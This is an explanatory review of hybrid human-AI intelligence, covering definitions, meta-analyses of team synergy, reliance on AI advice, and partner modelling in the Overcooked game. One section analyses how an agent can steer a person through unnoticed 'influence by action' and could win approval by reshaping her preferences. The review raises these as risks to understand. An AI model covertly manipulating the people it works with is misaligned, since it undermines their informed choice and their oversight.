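# Hybrid Intelligence: AI Agents That Coordinate with People and Nudge Them toward Shared Goals

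## What hybrid intelligence is and how an agent can influence a partner

Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence to reach goals neither could reach alone, with each improving by learning from the other. The term describes a design goal more than a kind of software. For example, a doctor might read scans with the help of a program, correct its mistakes, and over the years learn from it to spot signs of disease she used to miss. This would be hybrid intelligence, provided the two together diagnose better than either does alone.

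Much of the research concerns AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it, often over many steps. To work well with a person, an agent has to anticipate what the person will do, but its own behaviour will almost unavoidably influence what they do.

### Two definitions

*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) defines the term by three conditions. The person and the AI work collectively, so that what one does depends on what the other does. Together they get results that neither could have got separately. Both also keep improving by learning from each other, so an evaluator has to measure each partner's progress as well as their joint output. Working together could produce better results because the partners have complementary strengths. People bring intuition, empathy and a feel for unusual cases outside the data, while machines bring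 speed and consistent weighing of many factors. This list of strengths is now more dated than the definition, which requires only that the partners be good at different things.

Their main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from expert human games, beat world-class players, and then changed how professionals play. AlphaGo and human players did learn from each other, but it is an odd example because AlphaGo and its opponents were never a team, so it is hard to say what the superior joint result was.

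In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) also define hybrid intelligence by goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone, but they add that the system should augment human intellect instead of replacing it. They include ethical, legal and societal considerations in the definition. They discuss learning later, as one of four research challenges (the systems should be collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable), and emphasize the machine's learning. In one of their scenarios, a robot dog keeps a teenage leukaemia patient company in hospital, answers simple questions about diet and schedule, and refers harder ones to medical staff.

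The two definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a scheduling program and a dispatcher get better results every month, but the dispatcher learns nothing and forgets a good deal. The pair doesn't meet the definition by Dellermann and colleagues, which requires both partners to improve. It could meet the one by Akata and colleagues if the dispatcher's abilities still contribute to the results and the ethical conditions hold. Now suppose a salesman and an AI teach each other to sell people things they don't need. Only the definition by Akata and colleagues gives grounds for excluding this pair, because it includes ethical conditions.

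*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that many advocates of hybrid intelligence overlook a risk to the people involved, whose reflective knowledge may atrophy unless norms govern how they use the AI. If that happens, mutual learning may be the hardest condition to meet. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of this kind of learning, also holds that a hybrid team should benefit both members.

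Other papers use the term more strictly or more loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reserve "hybrid" for cases where a person thinks through the machine, such as a surgeon who sees structures beneath the tissue in an augmented-reality overlay and could not form the same judgement without it. They use "complementary" for cases such as a radiologist who reviews the scan and weighs the program's flags against the patient's history. Berger (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, applies "hybrid" to a rule under which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person breaks ties. The broad sense is more useful for studying influence, since an agent can steer a person whether or not their thinking has merged.

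### Amplification, automation and the loop

Intelligence amplification is the older idea, and the term is usually credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) used it for a system made of a trained person together with language, methods and tools, including computers. Such a system would show more intelligence than "an unaided human" could. His example is an architect who designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the views and checks whether a window will blind drivers on the road.

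Augmentation means that a person working with AI does better than the person alone, which is the comparison Engelbart used. Synergy is stricter because it requires the pair to do better than either would alone. If a doctor gets 80% of cases right, a program 90%, and the doctor with the program 87%, there is augmentation without synergy, and patients would do better with the program by itself. Engelbart had little need to compare the pair with the computer alone, because no computer in 1962 could design a building unassisted. Dellermann and colleagues do need that comparison, and experiments suggest that human-AI teams often fail to achieve synergy.

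In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) came closer to the present idea. He distinguished symbiosis from tools that merely extend a person and from "semi-automatic" systems, in which people do whatever jobs engineers failed to automate. In a symbiosis each side depends on the other, as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it do. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would do the large amount of routine work. Licklider logged his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He expected machines to outdo the brain at most things eventually, and thought the partnership might last 10 years or 500 until then.

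Full automation leaves no partner to predict or persuade within the task it takes over. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function a human formerly carried out.

Human-in-the-loop machine learning uses people mostly to improve the model by labeling examples, correcting errors or giving advice. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that what matters is who decides. When a video recommender takes corrections from people and then picks the next video, the AI decides. When a physician prescribes steroids for a knee injury and a program alerts them that the patient is diabetic, the physician decides. Natarajan and colleagues call this second arrangement AI-in-the-loop. Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy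 Human Computation*, make much the same distinction and treat hybrid intelligence as a separate category, defined by a reciprocal relationship between people and AI.

Baum and Laux, however, describe a person as "in the loop" when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, such as a mandatory sign-off. Such a person may therefore have the authority that Natarajan and colleagues say people in the loop lack.

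### Three channels of influence

From the start, Akata and colleagues have wanted systems to understand how people cooperate and to take "actions that can positively influence human collaboration". An agent can do this through three channels, which a single office example can illustrate. An agent is comparing suppliers for a purchasing manager. It can extract prices and compute costs by itself, but only the manager can phone the suppliers' other customers for references, and the order will probably turn out better if she does.

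The agent can make a request, which means openly asking the person for information, a decision or an action. She may refuse. For example, the agent can write to her and ask her to call. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the agent continues any work that does not depend on the answer while its question is pending. It can also search existing records for the answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

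The agent can also nudge its partner. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. *Rethinking nudge* (Mongin and Cozic, 2018) quotes their definition of a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in a predictable way", so long as it forbids no option and does not significantly change economic incentives. Choice architecture is the way options are presented to people. The full definition, given in the explainer *What Is a Nudge?*, also requires the intervention to be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts, but banning junk food does not. Mongin and Cozic repeat a counterexample that shows why the last condition is needed. Without it, electroshock therapy would count as a nudge, because it forbids nothing and alters no prices. In the office, the agent might put "call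 references" at the top of the manager's list for the morning, where she can skip it with a click.

Mongin and Cozic find that the word "nudge" is used for three different ideas: a very slight change in the conditions of choice, an intervention that exploits failures of rationality, and an intervention that relieves the harm such failures do. None of these implies another. The list in the office is a nudge in the first sense, and it would still be one if the manager were perfectly rational and simply short of time.

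Software can nudge people in many ways. Vu and Tagliabue (2025), in *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, describe phones that block apps on a default schedule and a browser plug-in that delayed Facebook posts for ten seconds. Many users edited or dropped their posts during the delay, but many also found it annoying. In Vu and Tagliabue's own seven-day trial of app limits and scheduled downtime with 17 young adults, screen time did not drop significantly, though a trial that small could easily miss a real drop. Since a nudge by definition alters behaviour, designers have to measure whether a feature does so before calling it a nudge.

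The last channel is influence by action, in which the agent changes a person's behaviour through its own moves in a shared task, without asking. For example, the agent fills in every cost and drafts the order, leaving the references as the only unfinished job. The manager wants to be done, so she calls them. The agent hasn't sent her a message asking her to do so or changed how her list looks.

The channels can overlap, because a request has to be worded somehow and the wording can nudge. But they differ in how easily a person can notice and resist them. A request is explicit, and a nudge may be visible to someone who looks for it. Influence by action can look like ordinary work, in which case the manager may not realise there was anything to refuse.

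### The common formal core

In all three channels the agent faces the same problem. It picks the policy that maximises the expected shared reward, given its prediction of how the person will respond:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t, h_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t), \quad h_t \sim \hat{P}(\cdot \mid x_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $h_t$ is the person's, and $x_t$ is everything the agent has observed so far. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed. The reward function $R$ scores outcomes, and developers train or program the agent to maximise it. The horizon $T$ is the number of future steps the agent takes into account when it compares actions. $\hat{P}$ is the partner model, the agent's representation of the person, which it uses to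 predict her response. The expectation averages over her possible responses and the ways the situation might then develop.

The agent can plan to influence the manager because its prediction $\hat{P}$ depends on its current action $a_t$ and on its past actions, which are included in $x_t$. If its predictions ignored its own actions, the agent could still adapt to the manager, but it couldn't plan to change what she does.

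For example, suppose an order is worth 10 if the manager calls for references and 4 if she doesn't, and the horizon is a single order.

| What the agent does | Chance that she calls | Cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Nudge: puts the calls at the top of her list | 0.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Influence by action: finishes everything else first | 0.7 | 0.5 (delay) | 7.7 |
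| Request: asks her to call | 0.8 | 1 (interruption) | 7.8 |

The request scores slightly higher. If the penalty for interrupting her is 1.5 instead of 1, the request's score drops to 7.3 and the agent relies on its own moves instead. The calculation compares an open request with an unnoticed manoeuvre only by their results, unless the designer writes a preference between them into $R$.

The agent's horizon matters just as much. Suppose the agent can also explain to the manager why references matter, which lowers the total payoff by 4 but leads her to call 80% of the time without prompting. Over a single order this yields 4.8, worse than doing nothing. Over ten orders it yields 84, compared with 78 for a fresh request each time, and it is the better option from the fifth order on. An agent therefore has a reason to teach someone only if its horizon is long enough. The calculation doesn't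 take into account whether the change is good for her.

### What "shared goal" can mean

The formula takes $R$ as given and shared, but Dellermann and colleagues note in their definition that the partners' goals may not align. A related taxonomy, *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma and colleagues, 2021), sorts the goals of person and AI into common, adversarial and independent. Its example of a common goal is a recommender system such as Netflix's, which learns a user's tastes to make suggestions.

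That example is less certain than it looks because it depends on what counts as the goal. A viewer at eleven at night wants another episode, and if the goal is what she wants now, a recommender that supplies one shares it. But she may have set her phone at noon to lock its apps at ten. If the goal is what she would endorse later, on reflection or just the next morning, the recommender helps by letting her go to bed. And the company may score the system by hours watched, which can rise even if she gets neither what she wanted nor what she would endorse. The office example involves the same three kinds of goal. The manager wants the order gone by five, next month she will be glad if she made the calls, and her department counts orders per day.

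A designer has to put one of these, or a mixture, into $R$, and each has a drawback. Present wants are the easiest to observe, but they include wants people regret. The score is easy to compute, but somebody else chose it. Later endorsement sounds the most respectful, but it can change while the agent works. Akata and colleagues mention in passing that preferences can shift during a collaboration, and the agent may be one cause. An agent that aims at the manager's future approval can therefore get it either by serving her well or by changing her preferences so that she approves.

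## When people and AI do better together than apart

Experimenters can test for augmentation and synergy (which many papers call complementarity) by giving the same task to people, to an AI, and to people working with the AI. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the two together do worse than the better of the two alone.

### Measuring augmentation and synergy

Experiments score performance in different units, such as percent correct or minutes taken, so reviewers convert each comparison into a common measure called Hedges' g:

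$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{pair}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the pair's average score minus the baseline score. The baseline is the person's score alone for augmentation and the better partner's score alone for synergy. The standard deviation $s$ measures the spread of individual scores, and $J$, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate differences. Suppose people average 70 points alone and 75 with an AI that scores 80 alone, and the standard deviation is 10. Then g is about 0.5 for augmentation and about −0.5 for synergy. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

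The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such effect sizes from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly used older, non-generative AI. In October 2026, the same researchers returned to the question with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

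| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, g (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy, g (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

The intervals overlap, so we can't conclude that synergy has become harder to achieve. But it is striking that the same pattern appeared in different papers and with a different kind of AI.

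The synergy figure in *AutoAnalysis* is the less reliable of its two averages. Only about one effect size in eleven came from an experiment that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. When Vaccaro and colleagues dropped 8 outlying experiments out of 54, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. For both averages, more than 90% of the variation between results is not due to sampling error, so neither is a good predictor of how a particular team will perform.

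### Relative ability and division of labour

In the 2024 data, whether people and AI together outperformed either one alone depended heavily on which was better alone. The pair outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One group of experiments in that review shows the contrast across tasks with the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73%). People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI's 73%. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more than either scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. *AutoAnalysis* reports a matching result for augmentation, in which people gained a lot from an AI that was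 better than they were but showed no such gain from a weaker one.

Dividing the work so that each partner does the part it does best also seems to help. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 data, the person instead made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. *AutoAnalysis* found more augmentation and more synergy where the partners divided the work. The 2024 review had only four effect sizes for divided work, from three experiments. They averaged 0.22, with an interval that extended well below zero. In one experiment, an AI learned both to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it predicted it would do better and passed the rest to the person. The pair reached 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries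 people wrote from scratch.

The type of task may matter too. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse on decisions, where people pick from a set of options (g = −0.27), and may have done somewhat better on creative work such as writing (g = 0.19, not distinguishable from zero).

These moderators deserve less trust than the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features in *AutoAnalysis* without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. The link between division of labour and synergy has a p-value of 0.031, which chance will occasionally produce in a long series of tests. Explanations from the AI made no detectable difference in 2024 but were associated with more augmentation in 2026.

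The automated method adds uncertainty. AI agents ran the search, narrowed 15,495 records down to 420 papers, and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from a different model family check another 30. The second agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But the samples were small, two models can make the same mistake, and nobody knows how many eligible papers the agents missed. The main reason to believe the headline result is that it matches the 2024 result, which people produced by hand.

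### Knowing whom to trust

A person and an AI working together can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. For example, suppose they are answering a yes-or-no question. The person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
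| Person right | 56% | 14% |
| Person wrong | 24% | 6% |

They agree on 62% of questions, and there is nothing to decide. They disagree on the other 38%, and then exactly one of them is right. If $q$ is the share of disagreements that the pair settles correctly, its accuracy is

$$0.56 + 0.38\,q$$

Always following the AI settles 24 of every 38 disagreements correctly and gives 80% accuracy overall. Tossing a coin gives 75%, and a perfect chooser would reach 94%. So the pair achieves synergy only if it settles more than 63% of disagreements correctly, while augmentation requires more than 37%, which even a coin toss achieves. A pair can therefore improve on the person without knowing whom to trust, which may largely explain why augmentation is common and synergy is rare.

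In practice, a person's errors and an AI's are seldom independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, show that settling disagreements by coin flip always yields the average of the two accuracies, but that correlated errors reduce what a better chooser could gain. In the example, a correlation of 0.4 lowers the perfect chooser's accuracy from 94% to about 87%, and the pair has to settle 71% of disagreements correctly to beat the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models rarely make errors different enough from people's to guarantee a gain in forecasting, and that prompting them to err differently had little effect.

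Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested something close to this example with real data. They used 3,957 questions on topics such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Committees of three people got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. A perfect chooser would have reached 78.0%. The researchers then tried to use the partners' confidence to choose between them, in 260 configurations. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better partner.

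Going by confidence failed partly because the models' confidence didn't separate their right answers from their wrong ones very well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, and their combination of people and AI beat the AI alone by only 0.4 points.

Well-calibrated confidence wouldn't be enough either. A calibrated AI is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, but it might be right in only 40% of those where an experienced doctor disagrees. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general version of this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns the partners' calibrated probabilities into an answer does worse than the less accurate partner in some situations, unless it essentially always defers to the same partner. The exception is when the other partner is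 completely certain, so one safe arrangement is to let one partner decide and the other fix only obvious errors. Otherwise the pair needs some assurance that their errors are independent, or a record of who turned out to be right in which cases.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a condition for synergy when a person makes the final choice. If the AI is the stronger partner and the pair always keeps an answer they agree on, there is synergy exactly when the person's overrides of the AI are right more often than wrong. They examined seven clinical studies and found synergy in three. In the other four, the AI was better than the clinicians, and the clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right.

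Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. Judging by their own counts, though, the clinicians in all four failures were, if anything, too stubborn. They kept their own answer in at least two thirds of disagreements. In the study of knee scans, radiologists kept their first answer in 440 of the 507 cases where they and the simulated AI disagreed, and they were right in 202 of those 440.

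In other studies, people do defer to the AI. When Shi and colleagues gave people three candidate answers from the model, the share of questions they got right among those the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, although their overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer advice raised the rate at which people followed the AI when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong ("appropriate reliance") from 61.8% to 66.9%. The change was detectable only on questions the AI got right. People who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, because it was right that often.

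### Learning when to rely on AI

If synergy depends on knowing whom to trust, people need a chance to learn this, and most experiments give them very little. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice, and participants were not told the correct answer after each question. Only ten of the studies gave this outcome feedback.

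Those ten did better. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). One plausible reason is that an explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive unless people can check how earlier explanations turned out. But the 0.30 average rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the set varied feedback while holding the rest constant, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

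*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied whether participants received feedback. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. With feedback, people came to trust the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which chatbot deserved their trust. Trust mostly began high and fell when people saw evidence of errors.

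This is good evidence that feedback teaches people how reliable an AI is overall, but synergy requires more. In the worked example, someone who learns only that the AI is the better partner will follow it and score 80%, the same as the AI alone. To score higher, they must learn *which* questions it gets wrong, and they can't learn that from a chatbot that is always right or always wrong. Many jobs also provide feedback late or not at all. A recruiter, for example, never finds out how rejected candidates would have performed.

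A person has almost no opportunity to learn from the AI in a single session of 30 questions with no answers given, so the meta-analyses also provide limited evidence about hybrid intelligence as Dellermann and colleagues define it.

### Which bar to set when the AI is better

Synergy gets harder to reach as AI improves. If the AI in the worked example were 95% accurate and the person still 70%, a pair that always chose the right answer when they disagreed would gain only 3.5 points over the AI alone. To gain anything, the pair would have to settle more than 89% of disagreements correctly. If accuracy is all that matters, it would then be sensible to let the AI answer.

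*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI compares with experts, describes a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 augmented the physicians' performance slightly, if at all, and there was no synergy, because physicians using GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. The trial used written cases, and the benefit to actual patients could be smaller.

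Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that average accuracy can mislead when a few rare errors are extremely serious, since a person who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if she catches those errors. This seems right, but a designer who keeps a person in the process for a reason other than accuracy should test whether the person serves that purpose.

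The usual reason for keeping a person involved is accountability. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) considers complementarity only in settings where people remain accountable for the final decision. Someone does need to answer for a denied loan or a missed tumour, but having a person sign off on every case doesn't ensure real oversight. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms. It concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight and that the policies create a false sense of security. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that "human in the loop" is too vague a phrase to guarantee either oversight or better performance. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people recognised unsafe plans 89.7% of the time unaided but 81.2% when they saw the model's candidate answers.

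However, accountability doesn't require a person to make each decision. A hospital can answer for a program's results if its staff choose where to use it, audit its errors and can switch it off. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues similarly that, in research, authority should follow demonstrated competence while people stay accountable. Margondai and colleagues suggest checking reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

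The other reason to keep people involved is to preserve their skill. In one study, experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. Critics point out that the patients in the two periods differed, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly. Research on older tools mostly suggests the opposite. Across dozens of classroom studies, calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But the comparison may not hold, because a pupil with a calculator still has to work out how to solve the problem, and generative AI can do that too.

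If skill does fade, the person and the AI will also do worse together, because a person who can no longer do the task will struggle to notice the AI's mistakes. This is a reason for people to keep practising, and Margondai and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI, modelled on pilots' recurrent training in manual flying. It is a weaker reason to give a person the final decision on live cases, where mistakes made while practising could harm patients.

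## How an agent models its human partner

A pair can only beat its better member if it can tell which of them to rely on, but an agent that plans around a person needs more information about her than how often she is right. Its partner model, the $\hat{P}$ in the planning formula, contains this information. Suppose the purchasing manager still hasn't phoned anyone for references. She may see no point in references (her goals), lack the phone numbers (her abilities), plan to call after lunch (her current strategy) or have forgotten (the limits of her attention). These explanations call for different responses, since a reminder is useless if she lacks the numbers and annoying if she already has a plan.

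Developers can base the agent's model of its partner on a theory of how people make decisions, fit the model to records of what people did, or let the agent practise with simulated partners. The agent can then revise its estimates of a particular person while working with them. Most experiments with these methods use a cooking game.

### Overcooked and the trouble with self-play

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players control chefs in a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for it to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At each time step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand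 still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

The rules are simple, but the kitchen layouts make coordination hard. In Coordination Ring, the chefs walk around a central counter and collide if they go opposite ways. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a dish without the other. The game has become the standard test in this field. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts over 700 papers that use it to study how agents cope with unfamiliar partners.

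Self-play, in which an agent trains by playing with copies of itself, has produced programs that beat human experts at games such as Go. It works partly because an opponent's mistake in a two-player contest can only help the agent. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to show how cooperation differs. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for the worst expects 3 points and gets 7 if the person blunders. In a cooperative game, an agent that assumes a perfect partner tries for a shared payoff of 8, but both players get 1 if the person blunders.

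Agents that train together can also settle on conventions that nobody else would guess. In the card game Hanabi, agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the newest card was playable. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually learned to move in only one direction during each part of the task. When a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way. In effect, a self-play agent models its partner as a copy of itself, and this model predicted people's moves poorly.

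### Training against an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues addressed this by first building a model that imitates people and then training an agent to work with it. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings for behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict the action a person would take in a given situation. They then made this clone the second chef and used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to train an agent to score as highly as possible alongside it. In most kitchens they had to begin with self-play and phase in the clone gradually, because agents that started with a competent clone often let it do all the cooking. They trained a second clone on the other half of the recordings to stand in for an unfamiliar person in simulated tests.

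When paired with that second clone, self-play agents scored far lower than they did with copies of themselves, and the agent trained on the imitation did much better. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of three agents: a self-play agent, an agent from a small group that had trained together, or the imitation-trained agent. The imitation-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Its overall score was statistically significantly higher than both of theirs (p = 0.01 against self-play).

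The lead over self-play depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues dropped 41 games. Some had ended early, and in many others people mostly watched the agent or stood in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With every game included, the p-value for the comparison with self-play rises to 0.06.

The benefit also depended on how well the clone modeled people. In two kitchens it was a very poor model, and the agent trained with it did less well. A planning program did well with an exact model of its simulated partner, but when its model was a clone that differed somewhat from the partner, the two often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing.

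### Inferring a strategy during play

A single clone treats everyone alike. But one person likes to fetch onions, another prefers to deliver, and either may switch halfway through. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent called TALENTS that infers its partner's latent strategy in four steps:

1. A neural network compresses a stretch of recorded play into a short list of numbers. A second network takes those numbers and the current situation and predicts the player's next few actions. Because the two networks train together, the numbers come to capture what distinguishes one way of playing from another.
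2. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into groups, each of which stands for one strategy.
3. The agent trains with simulated partners from every group. It receives the partner's group as an input, so it learns a suitable response to each strategy.
4. In a game with a new partner, the agent has to work out the group for itself. At every step it compares what each strategy predicted with what the partner did, shifts its belief towards the strategies that predicted well, and plays the response to the likeliest one.

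In its simplest form, the update in the last step is Bayes' rule:

$$w_c^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_c\; p(a \mid c)}{\sum_k w_k\; p(a \mid k)}$$

Here $w_c$ is the agent's belief, before the move, that the partner is following strategy $c$, and $p(a \mid c)$ is the probability that someone following $c$ would make move $a$ in this situation.

Suppose there are only two strategies, cooking and serving, and the agent starts with 50% on each. A cook heads for the onions 80% of the time and for the plates 20% of the time, and a server does the reverse. If the partner heads for the onions, the agent's belief that she is cooking rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%. A second move toward the onions raises it to 94%, and after ten the odds that she is cooking are about a million to one.

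That is far too certain if she might change her mind. If she switched to serving then, she would have to make eleven moves towards the plates before the agent favoured the right strategy. TALENTS avoids this by spreading a small share of the total belief evenly over all strategies after every step. The table shows the agent's belief that she is cooking, with and without 10% being spread this way.

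| Moves so far | Bayes' rule alone | With 10% spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 towards the onions | 80% | 77% |
| 2 towards the onions | 94% | 89% |
| 10 towards the onions | over 99.99% | 93% |
| Then 1 towards the plates | over 99.99% | 75% |
| Then 2 towards the plates | over 99.99% | 44% |

With sharing, the agent changes its response after two moves, but two stray moves can also mislead it. Because it responds only to the leading strategy, it acts the same way whether it gives that strategy a 56% or a 93% probability. In a simulated test where the partner changed strategy halfway through the game, a version without sharing failed to update and earned less in the second half.

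The method is mathematically guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best-fitting sequence of known strategies, as long as the partner doesn't switch strategies too often. The guarantee covers the predictions, not the points scored. If someone plays unlike any of the groups, even the best-fitting strategy may fit badly. The developers acknowledge that the agent can truly generalise only to people who behave much like the partners in its training data.

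Instead of sorting strategies into groups, Zhang and colleagues train their agent, CECP, to predict the next state of the whole kitchen. That state depends partly on the partner's move, so the network has to represent how the partner plays to predict it well. Although the network was given no information about skill, a simple classifier could use its internal activity to tell, better than chance, whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier became more accurate as the game went on. With people, its estimates loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience they reported. The agent also acted differently with partners of different skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, but with a novice it used the onion to complete the soup in the other pot, so that at least one soup got cooked.

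*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) does without an explicit estimate of the partner. Its agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it predicts the best response from the current situation and its last five games with a partner. Giving it more than five games made it worse, probably because the older games no longer reflected its current partner. When a simulated partner suddenly changed style, the agent recovered within six games. Six games take about four minutes at the pace of the paper's experiment with people, which is a long time for a human partner to wait.

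### Simulated partners to practise with

All three agents learned from simulated partners, so their partner models can be no better than the simulations. One common method, fictitious co-play, trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies from early, middle and late in training to represent beginners and experts. Another method, MEP, gives the simulated partners a bonus for behaving differently from one another. Developers can also give each partner a hidden preference, such as a strong dislike of picking up dishes.

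Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, argue that no such collection can cover what people do in complex tasks, because it would need a separate agent for every strategy. Their method, GAMMA, compresses recorded play into lists of numbers, much as TALENTS does, and then samples new lists, each of which produces a new partner. A small amount of human data can steer the sampling towards partners that play like people. In tests with people, agents trained with GAMMA did better than agents trained with the original populations. Contrary to earlier published results, they also found that training on human data was highly effective, especially in a more complex kitchen.

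Varied behaviour alone doesn't make a population of training partners useful. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in four populations behaved. Their own partners varied least on average, scoring 0.30 compared with 0.43 for the most varied population, but the agent trained with them did best with people. One likely reason is that it had practised in many kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had suspected that having to learn many layouts would give an agent more general habits, closer to those of people. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Jha and others supported this, since self-play across many kitchens produced agents that worked well with people. But training in many environments wasn't enough on its own either. In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at the same goal, an agent trained by self-play across many environments got about half of CECP's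 score with new partners in new places.

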